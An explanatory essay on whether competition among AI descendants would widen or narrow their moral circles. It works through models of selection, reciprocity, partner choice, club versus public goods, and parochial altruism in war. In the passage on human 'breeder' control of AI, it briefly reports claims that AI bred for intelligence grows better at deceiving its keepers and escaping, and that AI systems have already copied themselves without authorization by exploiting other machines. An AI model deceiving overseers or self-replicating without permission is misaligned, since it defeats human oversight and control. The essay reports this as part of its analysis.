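# Would competition among AI descendants widen or narrow their moral circles?

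## Moral circles, AI descendants and selection: what the question asks

AI descendants are future artificial minds that arise from today's AI systems and society through copying, modification and redesign. Suppose two equally capable lineages of them draw on the same supply of chips and electricity. Members of one lineage care about outsiders and will use resources to rescue a rival's failing machines or to spare weaker creatures living on the site of a planned data center. Members of the other use resources only for their own lineage. Which kind would be more common after a thousand generations?

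Small differences compound over that many generations. If the lineages start at equal size, caring slows growth by 1 percent per generation, and outsiders give nothing in return, about one mind in 23,000 belongs to the caring lineage at the end. If caring slows growth by only a tenth of a percent, that lineage keeps roughly 27 percent of the population. If outsiders return the help, so that the caring lineage grows 1 percent faster than its rival, the indifferent lineage ends up with almost none of the population. This process is called competitive selection, in which variants that gain more resources or make more copies become a larger share of the population. Its effect on concern for outsiders depends on how much caring slows growth, who returns the help, and whether the returned help rewards caring itself or behavior that an uncaring mind could imitate.

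### What a moral circle is

An agent's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests it counts for their own sake, together with how much each counts. A being that the agent protects only as a tool or a customer is outside the circle. Membership is a matter of degree. *Moral circles* (MichaelA 2020), an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives several reasons why someone might count a cow but count a person more. They may think a person's life can go better or worse than a cow's can, or that the same amount of welfare matters more in a person, or they may be less sure that cows have any moral standing.

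A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally, whether or not it can help or harm anyone. An agent's moral circle contains the beings whose interests the agent treats as mattering morally, and these may not be the actual moral patients. An AI lineage could exclude beings that suffer, or care a great deal about programs that feel nothing.

"Circle" is also a slightly misleading word, because concern can widen in one direction and shrink in another. The dimensions MichaelA lists include kinship, physical distance, distance in time, species, intelligence and the material a mind runs on. If one person cares about every animal now alive but hardly at all about the future, and another cares about all the humans who will ever live but no animals, neither has the wider circle overall. An AI lineage might likewise care about every artificial mind, including its rivals, but no biological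 creature. Competition most directly affects how a lineage treats its competitors, but many possible moral patients are not competitors, and a lineage could make peace with its rivals while still ignoring those others.

Concern can show in attitudes or in conduct, and neither reliably indicates the other. One lineage might judge an outsider's suffering to be as bad as its own but never give up an hour of computing time to prevent it. Another might devote substantial resources to keeping a neighbor's servers running because a failure there would spread to its own. The first lineage includes outsiders in its moral circle, though this does little for them, while the second does not include them. Selection acts on what agents do, so it cannot favor or disfavor an attitude that never changes conduct unless other agents can detect the attitude and respond to it.

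*The Expanding Circle* (Singer, 1981) gives the best-known account of how moral circles have changed. Singer took the image from the historian W. E. H. Lecky. In the book's epigraph, from *History of European Morals*, Lecky describes benevolence as embracing first the family, then a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally influencing the treatment of animals. Lecky thought that moral standards differed between ages but that this tendency was common to them. One of Singer's examples of the narrower outlook is a Greek tombstone from the fifth century BC for Pythion, who killed seven enemies and, according to the inscription, brought sorrow to no one on earth. Plato proposed that Greeks stop enslaving other Greeks, which left everyone else unprotected. Singer argues that moral thought has moved toward a universal point of view since ancient times, though practice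 lags far behind and historians have reason to doubt that the trend is so steady. He credits the movement largely to reasoning and expects rational social beings in any galaxy to drift toward impartiality, though the forces holding them back could be stronger or weaker than ours. Competition among AI descendants might be one of those forces. Singer also claims that the circle *should* widen until it includes every being able to feel pleasure or pain, and he could be right about that even if selection pushes the other way.

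### How selection could act on artificial minds

Natural selection occurs when individuals vary, the variation affects how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. These standard conditions, which Boudry and Friederich set out in *The Selfish Machine?*, come from the biologist Richard Lewontin and do not require DNA. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets all three, and there is direct evidence for variation and inheritance. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and build new ones from them, and finds that models in the same family markedly resemble each other. Whether a disposition to care about outsiders is inherited as reliably as other traits is a separate question.

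Software can reproduce in several ways. The simplest is copying, where an operator, or the system itself, starts another instance. A developer can also train a new model on an older one's outputs, which engineers call distillation. Purchase is less direct. When customers prefer one product, the revenue pays for the chips its successors run on. In deployment, a company or an army gives a task to one system rather than another, and Hendrycks expects firms with weaker designs to copy the stronger ones. In conquest, one group would seize another's hardware, by force or by intrusion, and run its own minds on it. Lo and Zhao (2026) argue in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that systems whose behavior leads to more replication become more common whatever their intentions.

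How AI descendants compete matters for their moral circles. A customer may well pay extra for a system that treats strangers decently, whereas a conqueror gains the hardware however it treats them. The speed of selection matters too. Hendrycks stresses that selection depends on generations rather than years, and several AI generations might fit into minutes, while a thousand human generations take about 25,000 years.

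An equation due to the geneticist George Price makes the bookkeeping exact. Let *z* be any trait, here the weight that a mind gives to outsiders, and let *f* be its fitness, meaning its reproductive success. From one generation to the next,

change in average *z* = Cov(*f* / average *f*, *z*) + average change in *z* from parent to offspring,

where parents with more offspring count for more in the last term. The covariance is the effect of selection: it is positive when minds that care more also reproduce more. The last term covers whatever happens to the trait in transmission. In organisms, mutations are small and random. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, points out that an AI that designs its own successor may produce something with little resemblance to itself, so the transmission term could be very large. Harris models this as a one-way walk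 along a branching tree of programs and proves that fitness need not rise at all. It does converge to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself. A caring lineage can therefore lose its concern by two routes. Its members may leave fewer descendants, or they may leave plenty and design them to care about something else. Harris's model has no communication between AIs and no way for them to adjust to one another, so it cannot tell us when kindness pays.

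For now humans do most of the selecting, since they decide which systems get computing power. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which a breeder with foresight can choose gentle animals even when breeds compete fiercely. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish such "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments and human control erodes, and they doubt that the breeder's position is secure. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that thousands of years of breeding made livestock easier to control, but breeding AI for intelligence also makes it better at deceiving its keepers and escaping. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry answers that the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest. Müller, Steels and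 Szathmáry (2026) respond in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in other machines, though they concede that this ability did not come from evolution. The two sides disagree mostly about timing. Both think that selection without human supervision would be dangerous, and the exact date when supervision ends matters less over a thousand generations than whether it ends at all.

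### The cost of helping

In the simplest model of cooperation, a helper gives up *c* and someone else gains a larger amount, *b*. If two agents help each other, each ends up with *b* − *c*, which is more than the zero each gets if neither helps. But whatever the other does, each agent is better off by *c* if it refuses to help.

In a larger group, the same problem is a public-goods problem, and it shows how selection can act in opposite directions at once. Suppose there are two groups of ten minds. Every mind makes 2 copies of itself per generation from its own resources. A helper gives up 1 copy (*c* = 1) to produce a benefit worth 5 copies (*b* = 5), which is shared equally among all ten members of its group, including the helper. Each helper therefore gets back half a copy for the one it gives up. Group A starts with eight helpers and Group B with two.

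| | Helpers at the start | Copies per helper | Copies per non-helper | Helpers one generation later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 of 10 (80%) | 5 | 6 | 40 of 52 (77%) |
| Group B | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 | 3 | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| Both together | 10 of 20 (50%) | 4.4 on average | 3.6 on average | 44 of 80 (55%) |

Within-group selection works against helpers, because non-helpers in the same group enjoy the same benefits without giving anything up. But Group A, which has many helpers, grows almost twice as fast as Group B, and this between-group selection is strong enough here to raise the helpers' share of the whole population from 50 to 55 percent. If the groups keep growing under the same rules, the helpers' share peaks at about 62 percent in the third generation and then falls, as non-helpers take over Group A from within. Between-group selection depends on something that keeps groups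 different from one another, such as groups splitting, dying out or keeping free riders from joining. Boudry and Friederich expect AI lineages to borrow heavily from one another, which would blur those differences.

Suppose instead that all twenty minds share the benefits equally. The helpers still help at a loss to themselves, but they are now universal cooperators, who benefit everyone, rather than parochial cooperators, who benefit only their own group. The two groups still produce 80 copies in all, but in both groups each helper now makes 3.5 copies and each non-helper 4.5, so the helpers' share drops from 50 percent to about 44. Group A, which has most of the helpers, grows more slowly than Group B because it gives more help than it receives. In this example, group structure sustains generosity toward insiders but not toward outsiders. For universal cooperation to last, helpers would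 have to benefit in some other way.

Lo and Zhao find the same difficulty between AI and people. An AI lineage sacrifices something to help humans, and if a more prosperous humanity then supports every lineage alike, the lineages that did nothing benefit too. In their model, helping survives only if humans direct their own help, such as restoring systems after a failure, toward the lineages that helped them.

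### Cooperation without concern

An agent's circle of cooperation is the set of beings with whom it trades, shares or keeps the peace, whatever its motive. The costs and benefits above describe this circle but don't settle who is in the agent's moral circle. Biologists call an act altruistic if it raises another's fitness and lowers the actor's own, and Singer warns that the word in this sense has nothing to do with motives. A parent who thinks only of a child's welfare is, in biological terms, spreading "selfish" genes, so selection can produce sincere concern. It can also produce an agent that behaves just as well out of calculation. Lo and Zhao deliberately leave motive out of their model, where an "aligned" AI is one that does humans a service at some cost to itself, whether or not it has a reason.

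Either circle can be wide or narrow, which gives four combinations.

| Circle of cooperation | Moral circle | How such a lineage treats outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | Wide | Trades and keeps the peace with them, and protects those who can give nothing back |
| Wide | Narrow | Trades and keeps the peace while this pays, and drops those who stop being useful |
| Narrow | Wide | Wishes them well but has few dealings with them, because of distance, mistrust or lack of means |
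| Narrow | Narrow | Ignores them or preys on them |

The top two rows are hard to tell apart as long as outsiders have something to offer. One of Singer's historical cases shows the difference. In much of Europe, the law once barred foreigners from inheriting property. The French National Assembly abolished this rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Within a few years, the Code Napoléon restricted the right to foreigners whose own countries gave the same right to the French, and that restriction stood until 1819. The change affected only heirs from countries that did not reciprocate.

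## How repeated dealings and reputation can spread cooperation beyond the group

The Code Napoléon's rule on inheritance was a form of reciprocity between countries. Reciprocity is direct when an agent helps those who have helped it, and indirect when it helps those who have a record of helping others. Neither kind requires the two sides to belong to the same group or care about each other, so reciprocity could extend cooperation even among rival lineages. How far cooperation spreads this way depends mostly on which agents meet and what conduct they reward.

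### Meeting again

When a helper gives up *c* so that someone else gains *b*, refusing pays better in a single meeting. Repeated meetings can reverse this, because a refusal today may cost the agent help tomorrow. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, derives the condition by comparing two strategies. Tit-for-tat players help in the first round and then copy what their partner did in the previous round. Defectors never help. Let *w* be the probability that the same two agents play another round, so that they play 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players help each other every time and each earn (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gains *b* in the first round and nothing after that. Defectors therefore cannot spread in a population of tit-for-tat players if

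(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*.

If an agent loses 1 by helping and the other gains 3, the chance of another round must exceed one in three for cooperating with a tit-for-tat player to earn more than defecting. When the chance is one half, two agents meet twice on average. Tit-for-tat players then earn 4 from each other, while a defector who exploits one of them earns only 3. When the chance is one in five, they meet 1.25 times on average, and tit-for-tat players earn 2.5, less than the defector's 3.

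Passing the threshold protects existing cooperation but doesn't start it. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 to each new partner and never gets it back, so a population of defectors is stable however often its members meet. With the same payoffs and a one-half chance of another round, tit-for-tat players outperform defectors only once they exceed half the population. If the chance is nine in ten, about 6 percent is enough. One accidental refusal can also set off a long run of retaliation between tit-for-tat players. A more generous version, which sometimes helps after a refusal, copes better with mistakes.

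This logic may explain why people are often kind to strangers they will never see again. *Super-additive cooperation* (2024) describes a hypothesis that our ancestors mostly dealt with people they would meet again, and that mistaking a lasting relationship for a one-off meeting harmed them more than the opposite mistake. Selection would then favor agents who treat every first meeting as the start of a lasting relationship. But an agent that could reliably identify one-off meetings would not have this reason to be kind in them.

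### Knowing a stranger's record

Reputation removes the need to meet again. In Nowak's model of indirect reciprocity, *q* is the probability that an agent knows its partner's record, and cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors. Two cooperators each earn *b* − *c*. A defector among cooperators gains *b* only when its partner doesn't know its record, which gives it *b*(1 − *q*) on average. Cooperators do better if

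*b* − *c* > *b*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

If helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, cooperators earn 2 from each other. A rare defector earns 1.8, less than they do, if they recognize defectors 40 percent of the time, but it earns 2.25 and its strategy spreads if they recognize defectors only 25 percent of the time. The calculation treats every reputation as either good or bad. Nowak noted in 2006 that nobody had exactly analyzed the realistic case, where reputations come in degrees and observers with partial information disagree about the same person.

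Group membership is not part of either condition, so a boundary between groups matters here only if it changes the costs and benefits of helping, the chance of meeting again or the chance of knowing a partner's record. Members of a lineage might have a 90 percent chance of dealing with each other again, but only a 10 percent chance of dealing again with any particular outsider. At the costs and benefits above, direct reciprocity would then sustain help inside the lineage but not across its boundary, even if no member preferred insiders or disliked outsiders. This favoritism would come entirely from the pattern of meetings, so it could fade if outsiders became regular partners. Reputation can also favor insiders if observers give credit only for help to their own group, because a good record then reflects only help given to that group.

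### Choosing partners

A tit-for-tat player has to stay with its partner and can only answer a refusal with a refusal, but many real agents can leave. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, call these two situations partner control and partner choice. Their animal example is the cleaner fish, which eats parasites off larger reef fish but sometimes cheats by eating the client's mucus. The client often responds by swimming off to another cleaner. It isn't trying to punish the cheat, but the cheat still loses a client. A chooser can also reward a helpful agent without giving anything up, because a place in a productive partnership is itself a reward, as Raihani and Bshary (2015) point out in *Why humans might help strangers*.

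Partner choice affects the terms of cooperation as well as the amount. An agent with no alternative will usually accept a bad deal, so very unequal splits can be stable under partner control. Agents who can find other partners will turn down any deal that gives them less than they could get elsewhere. If two agents have equal opportunities and contribute equally, each must get half, or the one with the smaller share will leave. If A contributes three units of effort and B contributes one, A must get three times as much, since A could otherwise play B's role in three other partnerships. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* (2017) reaches a similar result for agents that evolve in a market of partners, where their other opportunities determine how they divide the gains. This kind of fairness depends on bargaining position. Baumard and colleagues expect someone with a rare talent to get a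 larger share. A lineage that nobody else wanted to deal with would have to accept whatever it could get.

People do seem to choose partners in this way. Baumard and colleagues cite medieval European traders and Jewish jewelers in New York, who exchanged valuable goods without binding institutions because a cheat would lose future business. Among the Chenchu, a foraging people in India, an unpopular man could move to another group, but he usually had only two or three to choose from. A notorious troublemaker might find that none would accept him for long. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) asked people to choose between a rich but stingy partner and a poor but fair one. Participants put fairness ahead of wealth, especially when wealth was unstable. Agents may even compete to look more generous than their rivals, a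 strategy biologists call competitive altruism (reviewed in *Biological trade and markets*, 2016).

Partner choice might also select for motives. Baumard and colleagues imagine that Bob and Ann have both been reliable partners so far. Bob respects other people's interests when doing so benefits him, while Ann respects them because she values doing so. Ann is the better partner because she is less likely to cheat when she could gain from it. People are fairly good at reading motives from small signs, and a single slip in front of an unnoticed witness can ruin Bob's reputation. Baumard and colleagues conclude that actually being fair may be the most efficient way to appear fair.

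*The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* (2016) disputes this. If custom entitles a low-born hunting partner to no more than a third of the catch, someone who really cares about fair shares would give more than a good reputation requires. Someone who calculates, and who wants to look good to others and to themselves, could protect their reputation while giving less. The case for sincerity therefore depends on how well observers can read motives and how much harm a slip does to the person who makes it. Even if the case succeeds, partner choice favors fairness toward the people one deals with over impartial concern for everyone because, as Baumard and colleagues point out, nobody looks for a partner who would sacrifice them for the greater good.

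### Club goods and public goods

Gross, Méder and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of universal cooperation*, used a model to study which kind of cooperation reciprocity rewards when agents can cooperate either with their own group or with everyone. The model has two groups of *n* agents. In the first stage of each round, an agent can keep its one unit of resources, contribute it to a club good or contribute it to a public good. The club good produces a benefit b_CG that only the agent's own group shares, so contributing to it is parochial cooperation. The public good produces a benefit b_PG that both groups share, so contributing to it is universal cooperation.

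In the main version, each group has four agents, b_CG is 2 and b_PG is 3. A unit put into a group's club good returns 0.5 to each of its four agents, and a unit put into the public good returns 0.375 to each of the eight agents in both groups. Each agent receives 3 if every agent puts its unit into the public good, and 2 if every agent puts its unit into its club good. But whatever the others do, an agent earns more in this stage by keeping its unit. One group can also exploit the other. If one group puts everything into the public good while the other puts everything into its club good, members of the first group earn 1.5 each and members of the second earn 3.5.

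In the second stage, each agent meets another and can reward it, giving up c_h so that the other agent gains b_h. Universal cooperators help universal cooperators from either group, parochial cooperators help parochial cooperators from their own group, and free-riders help no one. The probability that an agent meets a member of its own group is *p*. When *p* = 1, agents meet only members of their own group, and when *p* = 0.5, they meet outsiders as often as insiders. Agents occasionally switch strategies, usually by copying another agent, and they copy successful strategies more often.

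Everyone in a group receives the same returns from the two goods, whether or not they paid in. A cooperator can therefore beat a free-rider in its own group only through the helping stage, where its advantage is

(chance of meeting an agent with whom it exchanges help) × (b_h − c_h) − c_c,

and c_c is the cost of the original contribution. Gross and colleagues set both costs at 1. Help must then be worth more than 2 to the receiver for any cooperation to survive, even if every meeting leads to an exchange.

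In closed groups, parochial cooperators have the edge. Take a group made up entirely of universal cooperators. They all help one another, and each gains b_h − c_h. If parochial cooperators make up a share *s* of the other group, each of them gains about *s* × (b_h − c_h) from helping and *s* × b_CG from the club good. Both types pay the same contribution and receive the same return from the public good, so parochial cooperators do better once

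*s* > (b_h − c_h)/(b_h − c_h + b_CG).

With b_h = 3, c_h = 1 and b_CG = 2, the right-hand side is 2/(2 + 2), or 50 percent. When parochial cooperators make up exactly that share of the group, the two types do equally well. Universal cooperators gain 2 from helping, while parochial cooperators gain 1 from helping and 1 from their club good. Above that share, parochial cooperators do better and spread, while also enjoying the public good that universal cooperators contribute to. The formula slightly underestimates the required share in very small groups, because an agent cannot meet itself. In a group of four, two parochial cooperators fall just short and three are enough.

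When groups are open, no outsider rewards a parochial cooperator, but a universal cooperator can exchange help with its own type in either group. When *p* = 0.5, universal cooperators do better than the parochial cooperators in their own group as long as the whole population has more universal cooperators than that group has parochial ones. Gross and colleagues find that universal cooperation wins out once universal cooperators form a simple majority of the whole population. In their simulations, which type dominates also depends on the value of help.

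| Value of help to the receiver (b_h) | Closed groups (*p* = 1) | Open groups (*p* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Parochial cooperators | Free-riders |
| 7 | Parochial cooperators | Universal cooperators |

When help is worth only 2.5, opening the groups ends parochial cooperation, and no other form of cooperation replaces it. Each exchange of help yields a net benefit of 1.5. Parochial cooperators now meet insiders only half the time, so they gain at most 0.75, less than the 1 they contribute. Universal cooperators can recover their contribution, but only if about two-thirds of the agents they meet are also universal cooperators. Gross and colleagues suggest that this may be why some groups restrict contact with outsiders.

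Helpers also need to be selective, and in this model even universal cooperators give personal help only to those who have earned it. In further simulations, agents who helped only one type of cooperator did better than those who helped every cooperator. Agents who contributed in the first stage but never helped in the second could undermine cooperation altogether, unless others noticed and stopped helping them.

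### What people did in the experiment

Gross and colleagues then tested the model on 336 people, divided into 42 sets of two groups of four. Each set played 20 rounds for money, with help worth 3 to the receiver. In the helping stage, people in half the sets met only members of their own group, while people in the other half were as likely to meet an outsider. Before deciding whether to help, participants saw the other person's group and latest contribution and, from the second round on, whether they had helped someone in the previous round. Participants could not track individuals from one round to the next, so they could base rewards only on these brief records.

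| | Closed groups | Open groups |
|---|---|---|
| Universal cooperation | 52% | 73% |
| Parochial cooperation | 37% | 20% |

These estimates come from the statistical model that Gross and colleagues fitted to the choices. Free-riding did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so open groups mostly redirected cooperation that would have happened anyway. Participants' decisions about whom to help explain the shift. They helped universal and parochial cooperators about equally in closed groups, but were more likely to help universal cooperators in open groups.

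The 52 percent in closed groups is well above what the simulations predict. In both conditions, participants who scored higher on a separate measure of concern for other people's payoffs were more likely to cooperate universally. Some universal cooperation therefore probably came from preferences people already had, which AI descendants might not share. Contact may also affect attitudes. When the groups were open, participants said afterward that they identified more with the whole set of eight than with their own four. But this was a self-report after about an hour of play, and people can identify with a collective without including its members in their moral circles.

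### How much contact is realistic?

The outcome depends heavily on *p*, and researchers disagree about its realistic value. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Reply to Gross et al.*, defend a similar model in which agents give personal aid only within their own group. In that model, local cooperators can replace global ones if about a quarter of their aid meetings are with like-minded agents, even when global cooperation would bring greater benefits. In the letter that prompted the reply, *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024) objected to the assumption that aid stays inside the group. They pointed to the open groups in their experiment, where participants gave similar amounts of aid to insiders and outsiders, and outsiders rewarded universal cooperators more than parochial ones.

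Schnell and Muthukrishna answer that a local group is the set of people one deals with most, so contact will usually favor insiders. The two sides largely agree about what follows from each pattern of contact but disagree about which pattern is common. That could differ between human societies and between populations of AI descendants. Where groups have no regular dealings, De Dreu, Gross and Romano (2023), in *Group Formation and the Evolution of Human Social Organization*, expect cooperation to stay within each group and the groups mostly to leave each other alone.

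A later experiment suggests that fairly little contact between groups can sustain cooperation across them if people are free to seek that contact. In *Free mobility across group boundaries promotes intergroup cooperation*, Gross, Götz and colleagues (2025) recruited 366 people and divided them into sets of two three-person groups. In some sets, each participant chose every round whether to meet an insider or an outsider in the helping stage. The researchers predicted that people would choose insiders and reward parochial cooperation. Most people did choose insiders, but universal cooperation was still significantly higher than in sets where people could meet only insiders. A few people who sought out outsiders were enough to sustain it. This weakens Schnell and Muthukrishna's objection but doesn't remove it, because meeting an outsider in the experiment was no harder than meeting an insider.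 Distance or mistrust would often make it harder.

### Large groups, small groups and those who cannot help

The number and size of groups also matter. Gross and colleagues simulated eight groups of 4 to 64 agents each and found that larger groups favored universal cooperation, even when boundaries were fairly closed. When they divided 128 agents into 2 to 32 groups, parochial cooperation increased with the number of groups, and each additional group lowered the share of universal cooperators by 1.2 percentage points. If this carries over to AI descendants, a few large lineages would favor universal cooperation more than many small ones would.

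But these larger simulations began with a random mix of all the types, so they show which type tends to win when each is already common, and little about how universal cooperators could spread from a handful. In the main model, which has only eight agents, a few chance switches can make universal cooperators the majority, but this is far less likely among millions. Some agents could be universal cooperators from the start if they had preferences like those of the more prosocial participants, but something other than reciprocity would have to explain where those preferences came from.

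The model also assumes that helpers always know what their partner contributed (*q* = 1 in Nowak's terms). It leaves out war between groups and gives every agent a new unit each round to spend on helping someone. A being with nothing to give would look just like a free-rider. It would still receive its share of the public good, because nobody could shut it out, but no one would choose to help it.

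## How conflict between groups can select for loyalty and hostility

In the models of reciprocity, no group can destroy another and take its place. When groups can do this, an agent that dies for its group may still help its traits spread, because survivors who share those traits can take over the defeated group's territory. Darwin suspected that war had strengthened human solidarity in this way. Choi and Bowles (2007) modeled this idea in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, with the frequency of war depending on the traits that agents inherit. Under some conditions, the model produces parochial altruism, which is sacrifice for one's own group combined with hostility to other groups.

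### Four types of agent

Agents in the model inherit two traits. Altruists give up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02 that their whole group shares, and non-altruists give up nothing. Tolerant agents deal peacefully with other groups, and parochial agents are hostile to them.

| Type | Pays for the group's benefit | Gains from peaceful dealings with outsiders | Fights in wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
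| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |

Parochial non-altruists are as hostile as parochial altruists, but they won't risk death for the group.

Within any one group, tolerant non-altruists do best. An altruist in a group of 26 gets back less than a tenth of what it contributes. When two groups meet peacefully, a parochial agent gains nothing, while a tolerant agent gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group, or about 0.018 in total if 70 percent of that group are tolerant.

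The simulation has 20 groups of 26 and starts with only tolerant non-altruists, so the other types have to arise by mutation. In each generation, every group meets one other group. Its members then produce and share the group benefit and have offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and 25 percent of each group moves to other groups at random. Offspring take each trait from either parent with equal probability, so the rules of inheritance do not link altruism to hostility. Because group size is fixed, a generous group can expand only by conquest.

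### One encounter, step by step

Suppose that two groups, North and South, meet.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerant agents of both types | 60% | 70% |
| Parochial altruists | 35% (about 9 of 26) | 15% (about 4 of 26) |

The encounter is hostile with probability

1 − (tolerant share of North × tolerant share of South) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58.

In the other 42 percent of cases, the groups interact peacefully. A hostile encounter turns into war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, here 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20. The overall chance of war is therefore 0.58 × 0.20, or about 12 percent. Choi and Bowles chose this rule, under which evenly matched groups seldom fight, because humans and other primates tend to avoid damaging fights with equals.

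*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles's list of their simulation's rules, gives the stronger side a ½ + ½ × 0.20 = 0.6 probability of winning. Otherwise the war is a draw, so the weaker side never wins. North thus conquers South in about 7 percent of all such encounters and draws with it in about 5 percent.

Each fighter has a 14 percent chance of dying, whatever the outcome, so a war between these groups kills about two fighters on average. In a draw, nobody else dies. If North wins, each remaining member of South dies with probability 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.5, and the offspring of randomly chosen parents from North replace the dead. North loses one or two fighters and settles about 13 of its young in South's territory.

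Those parents include members of North who stayed at home, so the fighters get no special reward. Surviving fighters benefit from having made victory more likely, but the risk of death far outweighs this. Choi and Bowles found that in most states of the population, an agent who switched to being a parochial altruist would lose more than the 0.01 that altruists give up. The type can still spread because wars break out between unequal groups, and the winners usually have more parochial altruists than the losers. Even when parents are chosen at random from the winning side, their children tend to carry more of both traits than the dead they replace.

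### Two lasting states

Over tens of thousands of generations, the simulated population spends most of its time near one of two states.

| | Warlike state | Peaceful state |
|---|---|---|
| Most common type | Parochial altruists | Tolerant non-altruists |
| Share of parochial altruists | About two-thirds | 4% |
| Share of altruists of both types | About 85% | About 15% |
| Share of tolerant agents of both types | About 15% | About 85% |
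| Encounters that are hostile | About three-quarters | 24% |

Each state sustains itself. When most agents are hostile, tolerant agents gain little, and groups without fighters lose their territory. Hostile agents in a mostly tolerant population miss out on the gains from peaceful dealings and rarely have a war to win. The population occasionally shifts from one state to the other by chance, and a shift from peace to war can take fewer than 200 generations. That is about 5,000 years for humans, but only a fifth of the thousand generations over which the rival AI lineages might compete.

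In the peaceful state, the typical member deals with outsiders because both sides gain, and contributes nothing even to its own group. AI descendants in this state would cooperate widely, but their conduct would give no reason to think they had wide moral circles. Tolerant altruists, who are open to outsiders and make sacrifices for their own group, remain a minority in both states. Even they never sacrifice anything for an outsider, because the model doesn't include that option. The model can therefore be used to compare loyalty with profitable peace, but not to test whether impartial concern would survive against either.

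Larger groups and higher migration both reduce the share of parochial altruists and the number of war deaths. Chance produces smaller differences between larger groups, and migration mixes the types across groups. Wars then become rarer, and the winners differ less from the losers. In this model, agents who sacrifice nothing mostly replace the parochial altruists. Larger groups also weakened parochial cooperation in Gross and colleagues' work on reciprocity, but universal cooperators took over.

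Conquest also reduces the differences between groups that make conquest possible. Wars are most frequent when parochial altruists make up 40 to 70 percent of the population, and they become rarer above that range because groups are more evenly matched. Victory doesn't enlarge the group to which the winners are loyal, either. The young whom North sends to South's territory become members of South, and they may be at war with North a generation later. Something similar could happen to an AI lineage that defeated all its rivals. Its branches might run on different hardware and compete for the same electricity, and loyalty to a branch could then be an advantage, as loyalty to the whole lineage once was.

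### How much war would it take?

In the simulations, 3.6 percent of the population dies in war each generation near the warlike state. Choi and Bowles compare this with an estimate for early humans, based on archaeology and studies of recent foragers, that is more than three times as high. Researchers dispute such estimates. Some think lethal conflict between groups goes back deep into prehistory, while others think war became common only recently, and it is hard to know how well recent foragers represent ancient ones. The estimate could be three times too high and still match the simulated death rate. But if ancient war was much rarer than that, this mechanism probably didn't shape human psychology.

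The death rate alone would not show whether war selected for loyalty. *Super-additive cooperation* points out that researchers would also need to know which groups fought each other and who died. A war between two equally loyal groups may kill many people without making loyalty more common.

War might also need less altruism than Choi and Bowles suppose. In *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies*, individuals go to war only when fighting serves their own reproductive interests, yet the resulting wars still fit broad patterns in the archaeological and ethnographic record. Frequent fighting is therefore weak evidence that a population's members are loyal to one another.

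Choi and Bowles claim only that warlike genes could have evolved together with altruism. They know of no evidence that such genes exist, and they stress that teaching and experience can redirect or override human hostility to outsiders.

### Favoritism without war

Favoritism toward insiders can evolve even if nobody fights. In a 2006 simulation by Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod, agents live on a grid of 2,500 squares, and each carries one of four visible markers that define its group. In every round, an agent either helps or refuses to help each of its neighbors, of which it has at most four. Each agent starts with a 12 percent chance of reproducing. Helping lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbor's by 3. Offspring settle in an empty square next to their parent. The agents have no memory, so each can only have one policy for insiders and one for outsiders.

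| Strategy | Toward insiders | Toward outsiders | Share of the population at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Helps | Refuses | 75% |
| Humanitarian | Helps | Helps | 15% |
| Selfish | Refuses | Refuses | 8% |
| Traitorous | Refuses | Helps | 2% |

Exploitation by selfish agents doesn't explain why humanitarians lose, because humanitarians reach about 84 percent of the population in runs without any ethnocentric agents. They also do about as well as ethnocentric agents at first, while the grid is sparse and clusters of different groups rarely touch, and in 16 of 50 runs they clearly lead for a while. But the grid fills up after about 300 rounds, and from then on ethnocentric agents win every time.

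Humanitarian agents are at a disadvantage at the borders between clusters. Suppose a humanitarian and an ethnocentric agent from different groups are neighbors, and each has three other neighbors from its own group with whom it exchanges help. Those exchanges raise each agent's chance of reproducing by 6 percentage points. The humanitarian also helps the ethnocentric agent, which doesn't help in return, so the humanitarian loses 1 point and the ethnocentric agent gains 3. The humanitarian ends up with a 17 percent chance of reproducing and the ethnocentric agent with 21 percent, so ethnocentric offspring take more of the squares that become empty along the border.

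But this result may have little to do with ethnic groups. Because offspring live next to their parents, 89 percent of the insiders that an agent meets are its relatives, so agents that help insiders are mostly helping family. If agents instead meet four partners drawn at random from the whole population in each round, about 86 percent of them evolve to help nobody and only about 10 percent are ethnocentric. And when offspring often receive a different marker from their parent's, so that the marker no longer reliably tracks descent, humanitarians overtake ethnocentric agents.

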